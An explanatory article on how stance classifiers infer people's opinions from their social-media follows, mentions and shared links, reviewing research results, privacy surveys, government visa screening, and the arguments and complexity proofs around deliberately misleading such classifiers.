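# Misleading stance classifiers by changing follows, mentions and shared links

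## How a classifier infers stance from follows, mentions and links

Stance detection automatically classifies people, or what they write, as supporting or opposing a target. The target may be a politician, a law, a social movement or a belief such as atheism. Researchers use stance detection to study polarisation and the spread of rumours, and a company may use it to find out who likes its products. Most systems use text, but some rely partly or wholly on a person's social media connections, meaning the accounts they follow or mention and the websites they link to. These systems can assign a stance to someone who has never written about the topic.

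Users control their follows, mentions and links, at least partly. Someone can follow a few accounts they disagree with, or stop linking to a favourite newspaper, which changes the classifier's input. In *Hiding opinions from machine learning*, Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan (2022) asked whether users of Twitter (now X) could modify their profiles to hide their opinions from stance classifiers. The answer depends a good deal on how a classifier infers a person's stance from a list of accounts.

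### Stance and the traces that indicate it

Stance means a person's position for or against a named topic. It differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of a text. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example of a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field. The tone is positive and Donald Trump's name does not appear, but a reader can infer that the writer opposes Trump. They also point out that a tweet with no clue to its writer's position is not evidence of neutrality, because the writer may have strong views.

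Much stance detection research has classified the stance of individual messages. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) sets out a research agenda for using language models to infer the stance of users instead. This difference matters for classifiers that use follows, because a follow belongs to an account rather than to any one post.

The classifier infers stance from a user's network features, each coded as present or absent. Contact features are the accounts the user follows. Interaction features are the accounts and web domains that appear in the user's posts and reposts. Links to two articles in the same newspaper count as one feature because only the domain is coded. A user who changes their own features to mislead a classifier is called an evader, and whoever runs the classifier is called the observer.

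### From a list of accounts to a score

A classifier needs numbers as input, so the observer usually makes a table with a column for every account and domain that occurs in the data of the training users, whose stance is already known. Each user gets a row, with a 1 in the columns for the accounts and domains in their own data and a 0 everywhere else. If the training users follow 100,000 different accounts in total and one user follows 400 of them, that user's row has 400 ones and 99,600 zeros. The row doesn't record how often the user mentioned an account, or in what tone. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Your Stance is Exposed!*, also tried counts, and a weighting that discounts items common to many users, but recording only presence or absence worked best.

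They fed these rows to a linear support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups. It learns one weight for each column, plus a constant, and computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where each x is the 0 or 1 in a column, each w is the weight of that column, d is the number of columns and b is the constant. A positive score means "in favour" and a negative score means "against". Since every x is 0 or 1, the score is just the constant plus the weights of whatever features the user happens to have. A zero contributes nothing.

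The weights come from the training users. Write y = +1 for a training user in favour and y = −1 for one against. The method looks for the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y · score)

The first term keeps the weights small, which is equivalent to keeping a wide gap between the two groups. The second term adds a penalty for every training user who falls on the wrong side or inside the gap, and C sets how heavily these errors count. The method has no information about what any account stands for, so an account that many supporters and few opponents follow will tend to get a positive weight, whatever it posts about.

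In an invented example, the topic is atheism and the constant is −0.3. Following a well-known atheist writer has a weight of +0.9, a comedian +0.5, a news channel −0.1, and an account that posts Bible verses −1.1. A user who follows the writer, the comedian and the news channel scores −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0, so the classifier labels them as in favour of atheism. If the same user then follows the Bible account, the score falls to −0.1 and the label flips, even though the user's beliefs have not changed. In a real profile, hundreds of features contribute to the score, so a single follow will seldom flip the label.

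This user attempted evasion, which means changing the input to a trained classifier without changing its weights. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the classifier learns different weights. If enough atheists followed the Bible account before the observer gathered the training data, the account's weight would move towards zero or even become positive. One person can attempt evasion alone, while poisoning usually requires control over a larger share of the training data.

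### The F1 score

The F1 score is the usual measure of how well a classifier recovers stance and whether an evader has misled it. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the label "in favour", precision is the share of users given that label by the classifier who really are in favour. Recall is the share of all users in favour whom the classifier labels correctly.

Take 100 users, 40 in favour of a topic and 60 against. A classifier labels 50 of them as in favour, and 30 of those labels are right. Precision is 30/50 = 0.60, recall is 30/40 = 0.75, and

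F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The classifier labels the other 50 users as against, and 40 of those labels are right. That gives a precision of 0.80, a recall of 40/60 = 0.67 and an F1 of 0.73. Stance researchers commonly report the average of the two stances' F1 scores, here 0.70, and often write it as a percentage.

When one side is much larger than the other, this average can be low even if the classifier labels most users correctly. If 95 users in 100 are in favour, a classifier that labels everybody as in favour labels 95 of them correctly, but its F1 for "against" is zero, so its average cannot exceed 50.

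### The SemEval-2016 tweets

Aldayel and Magdy tested their classifiers on labelled tweets that Mohammad and colleagues had prepared for SemEval-2016, a shared competition in language processing. The five targets were atheism, the statement that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. Mohammad and colleagues collected over two million tweets with hashtags about these targets, kept those with the hashtag at the end, and deleted the hashtag so that it would not reveal the stance. At least eight crowd workers then judged each sampled tweet from its text alone. A tweet entered the dataset only if at least 60 per cent of its annotators agreed. Fewer than 1 per cent of tweets expressed neutrality, so the third label, "neither", mostly covers tweets from which no stance can be inferred.

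The dataset contained 4,163 tweets, with the earliest 70 per cent (2,914) for training and the latest 1,249 for testing. Aldayel and Magdy give the training figure as 2,814, with 50 fewer tweets each for Clinton and abortion. In the competition, the best of 19 teams reached an average F1 of 67.8. Mohammad and colleagues themselves reached 69.0 with a linear support vector machine that used only short sequences of words and characters.

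Those numbers look less impressive next to the 65.2 scored by a classifier that simply gives every tweet the most common label for its topic, "in favour" for climate and "against" for the other four. The scoring method pools all five topics, so this rule gets some credit for both labels. When Mohammad and colleagues scored each topic separately and averaged the results, the rule's score fell to 40.1.

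### What each kind of trace reveals

Aldayel and Magdy studied which online signals reveal a stance. When they returned to Twitter to collect data on the users' accounts, about a quarter had been deleted or suspended, which left 1,969 training and 906 test tweets. For each remaining user, they collected an average of 2,552 posts from the user's timeline and 1,801 posts the user had liked, along with lists of the accounts the user followed and the user's followers.

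From this they built three sets of network features. The interaction set holds the accounts that a user reposted, replied to or mentioned, and the domains the user linked to. The preference set holds the accounts and domains that appear in posts the user liked. The connection set holds followed accounts and followers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the text of the labelled tweet. They ran everything twice, once with the labels "favour", "against" and "none", and once with only "favour" and "against".

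| Features | Average F1, three classes | Average F1, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tweet | 68.48 | 69.80 |
| Mentioned accounts | 68.17 | 69.89 |
| Linked domains | 55.47 | 69.17 |
| Mentioned accounts and linked domains | 70.11 | 71.56 |
| Accounts in liked posts | 64.60 | 70.70 |
| Domains in liked posts | 60.56 | 68.73 |
| Accounts and domains in liked posts | 62.94 | 71.25 |
| Followed accounts | 61.96 | 71.39 |
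| Followers | 52.68 | 62.91 |
| Followed accounts and followers | 56.42 | 65.74 |
| Text, mentioned accounts and linked domains | 71.85 | 72.49 |

The two-class classifier has no "none" label, so it gets every "none" tweet wrong, but it still does better overall. It finds more of the real supporters and opponents, which on this measure outweighs its extra false positives. Aldayel and Magdy connect this result to an argument from linguistics that nobody is completely neutral.

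The paper's main finding is that a user's network predicts their stance at least as well as their own words do. In the two-class column, this holds for interactions, likes and followed accounts, though the margins over text are under two points. In the three-class column, it holds only for interactions, and followed accounts drop to 61.96, well below text. The finding therefore depends on leaving out people with no visible stance, which is harder to do when scanning a whole population. Text plus interactions significantly outperformed text alone on a t-test, but not on the Mann-Whitney test, which makes fewer assumptions about the data.

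The pooled score probably hides some of the network's advantage, since the crude rule already scores high on it. If the five topics in the two-class test are weighted equally, text averages 55.8, followed accounts 58.2 and interactions 58.6. The best source also varies by topic. For atheism it was the accounts in liked posts, at 73.49 against 61.91 for text. For the feminist movement it was linked domains, at 61.24 against 52.21. For Clinton the best result, 68.21, came from combining followed accounts and followers, although followers did badly overall. Aldayel and Magdy attribute the weakness of followers to sparsity, because two strangers with the same opinion may well follow the same celebrity but rarely share a follower.

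In its announcement *AI can predict social media users' opinions* (2019), the University of Edinburgh put the success rate at almost 75 per cent and stressed that the method works for "silent users" who rarely or never post. But the classifier's F1 score of 72.49 is not the percentage of people it labels correctly. The dataset also included only users who had tweeted about the topic at least once. It is reasonable to extrapolate that likes and follows also work for people who never post, but the experiment did not include such people.

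The timing of the data also raises doubt, because one of the sample posts that Aldayel and Magdy print concerns Britain's 2017 general election, so at least some of the traces are later than the tweets whose stance they are supposed to predict. Aldayel and Magdy assume that stance is stable over short periods. Their check supports this, as only 19 of the 167 users with several tweets on one topic had tweets on both sides. Their labels also have an advantage over those in some later datasets, because the annotators saw only the tweet and did not know whom its author followed.

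In 2019 these were the best results on the SemEval tweets. They are now of historical interest, but work on hiding stance grew directly out of them. *Stance Characterization and Detection On Social Media* (AlDayel, 2021) repeats the comparison in one chapter and evaluates two methods of obscuring stance in the next, and Magdy co-authored the 2022 study with Waniek and Rahwan.

### Why different traces give similar results

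The accounts a user interacts with, likes and follows are mostly different, so overlap is not a reason to expect the three sets to perform alike. Aldayel and Magdy measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. If a user follows 100 accounts and mentions 100, and 18 appear in both lists, the similarity is 18/182, or about 10 per cent. For most users, the overlap between the three sets was between zero and 20 per cent for accounts and between zero and 35 per cent for domains.

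Aldayel and Magdy tested whether a small set of shared features explains the classifiers' similar scores by comparing only the features with the largest weights, up to the top thousand. The overlap was no greater than across all features, at most 10 per cent for accounts and 17 per cent for domains. The classifiers therefore reach similar scores from largely different evidence.

The most likely reason a classifier can infer stance from follows, mentions and links is that a stance comes with many other habits. People with similar beliefs tend to gather around the same accounts, which sociologists call homophily, and opinions on one issue correlate with opinions on others. Pavan and Paraboni's *Leveraging political alignment information for stance detection* uses this correlation between opinions to infer stances without new labelled examples for each topic. It assumes, for instance, that support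 for a right-wing politician goes with opposition to abortion. If opinions cluster like this, almost any sizeable sample of a person's activity will contain some indication of them, so an evader who cleans up one list will still leave signs of their stance in the others.

It also explains why some of the most heavily weighted features have nothing to do with the topic. Mentions of Goodreads, a book review site, predicted support for feminism. Reposts from the Sky News breaking-news account predicted an "against" stance on climate change, even when the news was about an election. A user who tried to hide a stance by removing everything on the topic would leave these features in place, and would probably never suspect that they were revealing.

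Mentioning an account can indicate the opposite stance from following it. In the interaction set, Donald Trump's account was among the strongest indicators of *support* for Hillary Clinton, because her supporters wrote to him to insult him. In the connection set, the same account indicated opposition to Clinton, since Trump's followers mostly liked him. Similarly, mentions of Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, indicated opposition to legal abortion. The 0 or 1 in the column records contact but not its tone, and the weight reflects who makes that kind of contact. An evader who mentions Trump to look like an opponent of Clinton could therefore look more like her supporter. Aldayel and Magdy suggest separating reposts from replies in future work, which would remove some of this ambiguity.

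Individual weights are still not fully reliable. For atheism, the Washington Post appears on both sides of the published list of leading domains in posts. A single weight in a two-class linear model cannot be both positive and negative, so the lists may merge several addresses under one name, or they may contain a mistake. Most topics also have fewer than 400 training tweets, and there are far more columns than users, so some large weights are bound to be due to chance.

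### The failure on climate change

Almost every feature set fails in the same way on climate change. The training data for the topic contain 176 examples in favour and only 8 against. Eight people are too few for a classifier to learn what opponents have in common, and it can keep its training errors low by labelling nearly everyone a supporter.

In the two-class test, eight of the ten feature sets that Aldayel and Magdy tested individually, including text, had an average F1 of exactly 42.86 on climate. A classifier gets this score by labelling every test tweet "in favour" when three quarters of them are, because its F1 is 85.7 for "in favour" and zero for "against". Only the mentioned accounts did better, at 54.14.

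This classifier would label almost any profile a believer, so a climate sceptic who gets that label has not hidden anything. A low F1 after a change to a profile is evidence of successful hiding only if the F1 was reasonably high before the change.

### Classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Newer systems rarely use a list of accounts alone. In *A survey of social media stance detection using non-textual features*, Cavalheiro and Paraboni (2026) observe that stance models have relied mainly on text, although platforms also provide other data, such as networks of friends. In *Few-shot Learning for Cross-Target Stance Detection by Aggregating Multimodal Embeddings*, Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga (2023) trained one classifier on the text of posts and one each on the networks of followers, followed accounts and likes, then combined their predictions by vote. They aimed to adapt a classifier from one politician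 to another with few new examples. The combination beat earlier systems by 11 to 21 per cent on average, but the networks did not help reliably until there were about 300 labelled examples of the new target.

*TwiUSD* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent test of follows together with text. Its dataset has 16,211 Twitter users labelled by their stance on Joe Biden or Donald Trump around the 2020 election. The classifier receives a user's posts and profile description, the follow links, and the posts of the accounts the user follows. A large language model first discards any of those posts that it rates as irrelevant to the user. BERT, an older and smaller language model, then converts the text into lists of numbers. The 30 per cent of these numbers that best fit the pattern of links go through a graph neural network, which combines each user's values with those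 of connected posts, and the rest go through an ordinary neural network. A final layer joins the two outputs and assigns "favour", "against" or "none".

This system reached an average F1 of 84.19 on Biden and 81.27 on Trump. RoBERTa, a text model related to BERT, reached 79.21 and 76.34, while GPT-4, prompted without training on the task, reached only 63.41 and 64.85. The graph network itself adds rather little, as scores fell by just over two points when Niu and colleagues sent all the features through the ordinary network instead. The system also transfers poorly between politicians, scoring about 45 when trained on one and tested on the other.

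These scores are weaker evidence that follows reveal stance than they seem. Nearly three quarters of the users in the dataset follow other users in it, and the annotators labeled these people by considering their own posts *and the stances of the accounts they follow*. A classifier that takes follows as input is therefore partly recovering a rule that the annotators applied. Homophily surely contributes to the scores as well, but the design makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

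A year later, the same research group extended the data in *DualDet* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which labels the stances of 22,906 users, including 2,598 bots, and adds vaccines as a third target. Language models did best. COLA, in which several instances of a language model take different roles and discuss a text, had the highest average F1 over the three targets, at 76.76. GraphICL, which describes the network to a language model in the prompt, reached 70.92. The labels again draw partly on follows, and Niu and colleagues warn that this may introduce artefacts of homophily and make some users easier to classify.

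Ranking systems across these two datasets would be unwise. Both datasets have 6,884 human users for Biden and 9,327 for Trump, which suggests that they are largely the same people. Yet JointCL, a trained text classifier, scores 75.97 on Biden in the first comparison and 35.54 in the second. A few hundred added bots can hardly explain that gap, so it must come mostly from how the researchers trained or applied the model. The general-purpose language models in these tests are also dated. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and its scores are a poor guide to what an observer could do with a current model.

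Language models have also begun to supply the stance labels themselves. *PolitiSky24* (2025) used them to label the stances of users on Bluesky, a rival of Twitter, and checked the labels against human judgement. The paper cautions that the users in its validation set, who were found through hashtags, may hold more extreme or clearly stated views than average. If so, quieter users would be harder to label than the validation results suggest.

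None of the scores from 2025 and 2026 isolates the effect of the follow list, so they cannot replace the 2019 comparison on that point. They do indicate that classifiers now rely mainly on the text of posts, which an evader who changes only follows and mentions leaves unchanged. Follows can still matter. When Niu and colleagues analyzed their system's errors on the 2025 dataset, they found that it often misjudged people with very few tweets and people who follow many accounts with neutral or conflicting positions.

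## Who wants to hide a stance, and from which observer

A stance classifier is a threat only to people who want to keep their stance private. To estimate how many people do, Waniek and colleagues surveyed 1,143 Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to be adults living in the United States who had held a Twitter account for at least a year. They earned $2.50 for about ten minutes' work.

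### How many users want privacy

Participants gave their stance on feminism, Hillary Clinton and atheism, choosing from five options between "strongly against" and "strongly in favor". They also rated how much they felt the need to avoid revealing each stance on Twitter, from 0 (wanted to reveal it) to 10 (strongly wanted to keep it private).

Between 10 and 23 per cent of people with strong views answered 8 or above, depending on the topic and the side they took, compared with 15 to 32 per cent of everyone else. On atheism, for example, 10 per cent of strong opponents and 12 per cent of strong supporters did so, compared with 20 per cent of moderate opponents, 15 per cent of moderate supporters and 25 per cent of people who chose "neither". Opponents of a topic usually wanted more privacy than its supporters. The exception was people strongly against atheism, perhaps because few Americans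 feel a need to hide their religion.

Waniek and colleagues conclude that stance detection is mostly a problem for people with less extreme opinions. This makes sense, since people with strong opinions have often announced them already. The high figures for "neither" are harder to interpret. Some of these participants may have had no view, while others may have withheld from the survey a view they also keep off Twitter.

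The survey question was about revealing a stance on Twitter in general and did not mention algorithms, so a participant who answered 9 may have been thinking of an employer or a relative. Waniek and colleagues tested their methods of hiding only against classifiers, and they say that the effect on human readers is unknown. The survey therefore covers a broader wish for privacy than their methods address.

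*Supplementary materials for Hiding opinions from machine learning*, by Waniek, Magdy and Rahwan, includes the answers and the full questionnaire, which suggests two more reasons for caution. The privacy questions come last, after many questions about what various accounts reveal, which may have made participants more worried than usual. Participants were also asked for their 2019 income, so the answers probably date from about 2020, before Twitter changed owners and before the American government began the screening described below. Waniek and colleagues also mention the "privacy paradox", the common finding that people who say they value privacy still post things that compromise it.

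### Guessing which features reveal a stance

Anyone who wants to hide a stance needs some idea of what reveals it. To test whether people know this, Waniek and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on each topic. For each stance, they picked the three words in tweets, three followed accounts and three mentioned accounts with the strongest weights, which gave 18 features per topic and 54 in total. Participants then said what stance they would assume a person held if that person used each word, or followed or mentioned each account.

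More than half of the participants got the direction right for only 20 of the 54 features. For another ten, more than half chose the opposite stance. On average, 33 per cent of participants classified a feature correctly for feminism, 39 per cent for Clinton and 50 per cent for atheism. Picking at random from the five options would be right 40 per cent of the time, because two of them count as correct for any feature.

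The features that participants recognised were mostly obvious. About 95 per cent knew that following Hillary Clinton indicates support for her, and 91 per cent knew that following a pastor's account, @baptism_saves, indicates opposition to atheism. But 76 per cent took the word "god" as a sign of opposition to atheism, while the classifier treated it as a sign of support, presumably because atheists who argue about religion on Twitter use the word a lot. Similarly, 62 per cent thought that people who write "feminism" are in favour of it, but the classifier had learned the reverse.

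Other features would have been hard for almost anyone to interpret. Only 6 per cent of participants guessed that following Imran Khan, whom the questionnaire described as the prime minister of Pakistan, indicated support for feminism. One of the word features was "feministsemst", which appears to be "feminist" joined to #SemST, a tag that the organisers of the SemEval competition added to the tweets, so it indicates support for feminism only in that dataset.

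These examples show a weakness in the test, which treats the classifier's weights as the right answers. The data for feminism cover only 524 users, who together followed about 250,000 accounts, and a classifier trained on another 524 people might well give Imran Khan's account no weight. Participants who guessed such a weight wrongly may still have understood how people with different stances behave. "Neither" also always counted as wrong, although it was a sensible answer for a feature such as mentioning Twitter's own account, for which 89 per cent chose it.

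Waniek and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not representative, since people who work on Mechanical Turk tend to be younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the average American. They also point out that participants had to judge accounts they did not follow. The questionnaire described most of these accounts but gave only the names of a few. An evader would be judging the accounts they follow, and someone who has followed an account for years knows far more about it and its audience. However, the results stayed much the same when Waniek and colleagues looked only at participants with strong opinions, or only at those who most wanted privacy.

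Despite these problems, the test gives some evidence that people can name the best-known accounts on each side of an argument but miss many of the less obvious features that a particular classifier uses. This hinders someone trying to remove every trace of a stance more than someone who only wants to add a few traces of the opposite one.

### The platform and the outsider

How much a user can hide depends on who is looking. Waniek and colleagues distinguish the platform's owner from an outside party. An outsider may have only what is publicly visible. The owner has every feature a classifier could use, as well as private details such as email addresses and phone numbers. It also keeps a record of users' past actions, so unfollowing an account or deleting a post may not remove the evidence. A user who never follows the account leaves no follow for either observer to find.

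The experiments on hiding model an outside observer. Waniek and colleagues used Twitter's API to download the follow lists of 2,234 users and about four million of their posts, and used no private details. They treat their results as a lower bound on what the platform itself could infer.

An outsider would find some of this harder to repeat on X today. The company ended free research access to its data in 2023, so outsiders now have to pay for the data or collect it in ways X forbids. In June 2024 X also hid each user's likes from other users, which removed one of the more revealing sources in Aldayel and Magdy's comparison. X still has all the likes, and follows and reposts on public accounts remained visible.

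Bluesky's protocol stores follows and likes as public records, which anyone with some technical skill can download without asking the company. An outsider can therefore see nearly as much of this data as the platform can. A user who moves there from X may expose more to strangers, even if they trust the new owner more.

A simpler way to hide from either observer would be a separate, anonymous account. Waniek and colleagues accept this but say their methods are for people who want to talk to others under their own name. Someone who uses Twitter to keep up with colleagues cannot easily do so anonymously.

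### Government screening in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented current screening of opinions on social media is the American government's review of foreign nationals. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), senior State Department officials described a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which would cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. It included AI-assisted reviews of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Automated screening predates this programme, and the Brennan Center's timeline (2019) includes three Department of Homeland Security pilot programmes, disclosed in 2017, that used automated search tools on the social media of refugees and visa applicants.

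The government has also increased what outsiders can see. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) instructs students, exchange visitors and skilled workers on H-1B visas to set all their social media profiles to "public". The department says it uses all available information to identify inadmissible applicants, including those who threaten national security or public safety. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the policy extends to religious workers and fiancés of citizens from 30 March 2026. Foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals were added on 1 October, according to IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026).

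These applicants can no longer decide which of their data is private. An anonymous account does not solve the problem, because applicants must list every username they have used in the past five years, and officials may treat an omission as misrepresentation, according to Mint's *US tightens social media vetting*. The article also reports that Stanford University's international centre advises against deleting large amounts of content just before an interview.

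Much of what is public about the screening of people already in the country comes from a lawsuit by three trade unions. In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the United Automobile Workers and two other unions allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for views it dislikes among visa holders and permanent residents. They say it penalises not only support for terrorism but also lawful speech, such as criticism of Israel or of the administration. These are one side's allegations, though the unions cite official statements and court testimony for many of them. When the unions first sued, a State Department spokesman said the people losing visas put citizens' safety at risk.

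It is not publicly known whether any of this screening uses follows or mentions. Nearly all the examples in the complaint are posts. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six visas over comments about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and published examples of the comments. According to the unions, training material for immigration officers includes a post showing a map with "Israel" crossed out and "Palestine" written in. The closest thing to evidence of network analysis is a purchasing document from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which justifies buying software from the company Penlink partly because it helps to "link subjects". That phrase could equally refer to social media connections or phone-location records.

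Private companies supply services for this screening. FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs* notes that the unions used federal spending records to list several of the agencies' commercial monitoring services. ICE had also asked private firms about staffing two teams of analysts to search social media for leads. The Intercept (2025) describes the exact tools as "shrouded in mystery".

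The methods Waniek and colleagues propose may not help a visa applicant. If the software searches for words, changing follows does nothing. If an official reads the account, a few uncharacteristic follows may look odd without hiding anything. An applicant who misleads a consular officer also runs a legal risk that a Twitter user hiding from an advertiser does not.

The screening shows that people change their behaviour once they believe someone powerful is watching. The Intercept reports a UAW survey in which 61 per cent of the 770 members who had heard of the surveillance said they had changed their behaviour. Among noncitizens, the figure was 84 per cent. The union is a party to the lawsuit, and the figures cover only members who knew about the programme and chose to respond, so they cannot be generalised to all foreign residents. The UAW mostly describes people deleting accounts, erasing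 old posts, making profiles private or no longer engaging with the union online.

### The case for misleading a classifier

The basic argument for hiding a stance is that people have a right to choose which opinions they share. Someone who follows a few hundred accounts has not agreed to publish their religion or their vote. Waniek and colleagues argue that data protection law does little to prevent such inferences, because it covers collecting sensitive data, not inferring it from what people share willingly. They also doubt a ban could work, since anyone can build a classifier in secret. The University of Edinburgh's *AI tools could boost social media users' privacy* lists authoritarian governments and fake-news sources among those who could use such classifiers to target people.

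Their view of the law may be too pessimistic, at least for Europe. *AI versus AI for democracy* (Auliya, Kudina and colleagues, 2024) points to Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions. But the ban has exceptions, including one for data that people have clearly made public themselves, which may cover follow lists.

Auliya and colleagues also make a more ambitious argument about elections. They start from the idea that a vote's democratic legitimacy comes from the discussion and reflection before it. Political campaigns can use a profile inferred from social media to send each voter the messages most likely to sway them. Auliya and colleagues call this manipulation if the campaign doesn't care whether voters understand how it is influencing them. They don't think education is enough, since the influence may be too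 subtle to notice and can work even on someone who notices it. They value privacy less for secrecy than for the room it gives people to think. A voter who gives the campaign a false profile will still receive propaganda, but it will fit them badly and leave them more room to think.

One example is John, who often tweets about renewable energy. A candidate who uses software to detect this can bombard him with messages on the subject. If John's data mislead the software, the candidate can no longer target him this way.

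The paper is conceptual and does not test its last step. Badly targeted messages might leave John freer to reflect, but he might also find them annoying, or be persuaded by something he would otherwise never have seen. The main historical example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested data from some 50 million Facebook profiles for use in political campaigns. Auliya and colleagues say that this helped several campaigns to win, but they rely heavily on the testimony of a former employee, Christopher Wylie, whose account of what the firm tried to do does not establish how many votes it changed.

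Most stance classifiers have no neutral label, and Waniek and colleagues warn that their methods are for people who wish to flip their apparent stance. An atheist who succeeds will look like an opponent of atheism, which helps if the observer is hostile only to atheists. But if John's false profile puts him in the other party, he may get that party's targeted messages instead.

### The case against

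The obvious objection to hiding a stance with misleading follows is that it is deceptive. How serious the deception is depends on what a follow means. Many users say that a repost is not an endorsement, and journalists follow all sorts of people, so an observer who treats a follow as a declaration of belief may be mistaken. It also seems less wrong to mislead someone who has no right to the answer. But friends and colleagues see the follow list too, and they have done nothing to deserve being misled. Each such follow also makes a cause the evader opposes look slightly more popular.

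Auliya and colleagues point out that if software advised a user to stop tweeting about energy and write about family and peace, his online friends might no longer recognise him, and if many people did the same, the platform would fill with posts that nobody meant. They suggest smaller changes, such as misspelling a revealing word, and a tool that shows users how much each change would confuse the classifier and their followers before they make it. Misspellings don't help against a classifier that uses follows, but the advice about informing users still applies.

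A more difficult objection is that evasion could damage research. If many people followed accounts from the other side to hide their stance, studies of polarisation would make society look less divided than it is. Auliya and colleagues answer a related worry by saying that their approach is evasion, not poisoning, so it would affect only the profile of the person who chose it. That holds only until an observer retrains the classifier on data that include the altered profiles, which can change other people's classifications too. A handful of evaders would make no difference, but a popular browser add-on might alter enough profiles to do so.

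The same add-on could interfere with the detection of coordinated accounts. Investigators can find networks of fake accounts by looking for groups that follow or repost the same unusual set of accounts. If the add-on recommended the same follows to thousands of honest users, they would begin to resemble such a network, and a real one could hide among them more easily. A propagandist could also use the recommendations to make a new account look like an ordinary supporter's. The amount of harm is uncertain because investigators can also use timing, text and technical data. Varying the recommendations would at least reduce the risk to honest users.

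Finally, users would have to trust the tool. Waniek and colleagues imagine an assistant that tracks how a user appears on a range of topics, and Auliya and colleagues warn that extensive access to personal data creates risks. The assistant would need to know a user's real opinions in order to disguise them. If its operator kept that information, the operator would have a list of users' hidden opinions more accurate than anything a classifier could infer from their follows.

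## Choosing which features to change

A tool that helps people hide a stance has to choose a few changes from many possible ones. In the 2022 data, the 550 users with a known stance on atheism followed 375,695 different accounts, and someone who wants to look like an opponent of atheism could follow any of those. Most people would accept perhaps a few dozen changes. Waniek and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem, prove that it can be very hard to solve exactly, and use two simple rules instead. But for most of the classifiers they test, someone who knew the classifier's weights could easily find the exact solution.

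### Actions, costs and a budget

Their optimal stance obfuscation problem has five parts. X is the evader's row of zeros and ones. 𝔸 is the set of actions open to the evader, such as following a particular account. A function c gives the cost of each action, and the budget B is the total cost the evader will accept. Finally, f is the classifier, which outputs 1 for the stance the evader wants to hide and 0 for the opposite one. The evader looks for the set of actions A, chosen from 𝔸, that minimises

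P(f(X_A) = 1), provided that Σ c(a) ≤ B

where the sum runs over the actions in A, and X_A is the evader's row after those actions.

The costs let the evader treat some changes as worse than others. For an atheist who doesn't mind following a newspaper but would hate to follow a preacher, the preacher gets a higher cost. Waniek and colleagues also suggest that an assistant could propose changes for the user to approve or decline. Declining an account has the same effect as setting its cost above the whole budget.

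Adding a feature can also take a different amount of effort from removing it. An interaction feature records only whether a user has mentioned an account, not how often, so someone who has mentioned a politician 200 times must delete 200 posts to change the feature from 1 to 0, while changing it from 0 to 1 takes a single post. Following or unfollowing an account takes one click. The 2022 experiments count changed features without accounting for these differences.

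The formula contains a probability because some classifiers break ties at random, so the same profile can get either label. For a classifier that always gives a profile the same label, the probability is 1 if the evader flips the label within the budget and 0 otherwise.

### Why the exact solution can be hard to find

Waniek and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when the observer uses a k-nearest neighbours classifier, whether the evader may only add features or only remove them. This classifier has no weights. It gives the evader the most common label among the k training users whose rows are closest to the evader's. Waniek and colleagues chose it because it is popular and its simple formula makes proofs easier.

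A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method quickly finds a solution in every case. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Strictly, "NP-complete" applies to a yes-or-no version of the evader's problem, which asks whether any set of changes within the budget brings the probability down to a given level.

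The proof translates another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a problem about hiding a stance. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each either true or false, and m clauses, such as "y₁ is false, or y₂ is true, or y₃ is true". Solving the puzzle means choosing values that make every clause true. A fast method for hiding a stance could be used to solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly, so hiding a stance must be at least as hard as 3-SAT.

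In the translation to follows, every variable gets two accounts, one for "true" and one for "false". The evader starts out following nobody and can add at most n follows, enough for one per variable. Every clause becomes a training user who has the stance the evader wants to show and follows the three accounts that would make the clause true. The training data also contain 2m users who have the stance the evader wants to hide and follow nobody.

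The distance between two users starts at 2n and falls by 1 for every account they both follow, unless one of them also follows the opposite account for the same variable. The evader therefore gains nothing by following both the "true" and the "false" account for a variable. The users who follow nobody stay at distance 2n. A clause user comes closer only if the evader follows at least one of the three accounts that user follows without also following its opposite.

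The classifier uses the k = 2m − 1 nearest neighbours. If the evader gets closer to all m clause users, these fill m of the places and users who follow nobody fill the other m − 1, so the evader gets the label they want. If even one clause user stays at distance 2n, that user ties with everyone who follows nobody, and under random tie-breaking the evader gets the wanted label less than half the time. To guarantee that label, the evader has to satisfy every clause, which means solving the puzzle.

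The supplement to the 2022 study works through a puzzle with four variables and four clauses. In one solution, y₂ and y₄ are true and y₁ and y₃ are false. An evader who follows the four matching accounts gets closer to all four clause users and wins the vote four to three. The proof for removing follows starts with an evader who follows all 2n accounts. Unfollowing the "false" account for a variable leaves the "true" one, and the rest of the argument is the same.

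The classifier in this proof is very unusual. Two users who follow nobody have identical rows, yet the formula puts them as far apart as any two users can be. The classifier also uses up to two thirds of its training users as neighbours, while k is normally small. An evader with unlimited follows could do no better when opposite accounts cancel out, so the difficulty does not come from a tight budget. The proof is valid, but we can infer little from it alone about the nearest-neighbour classifiers that people use.

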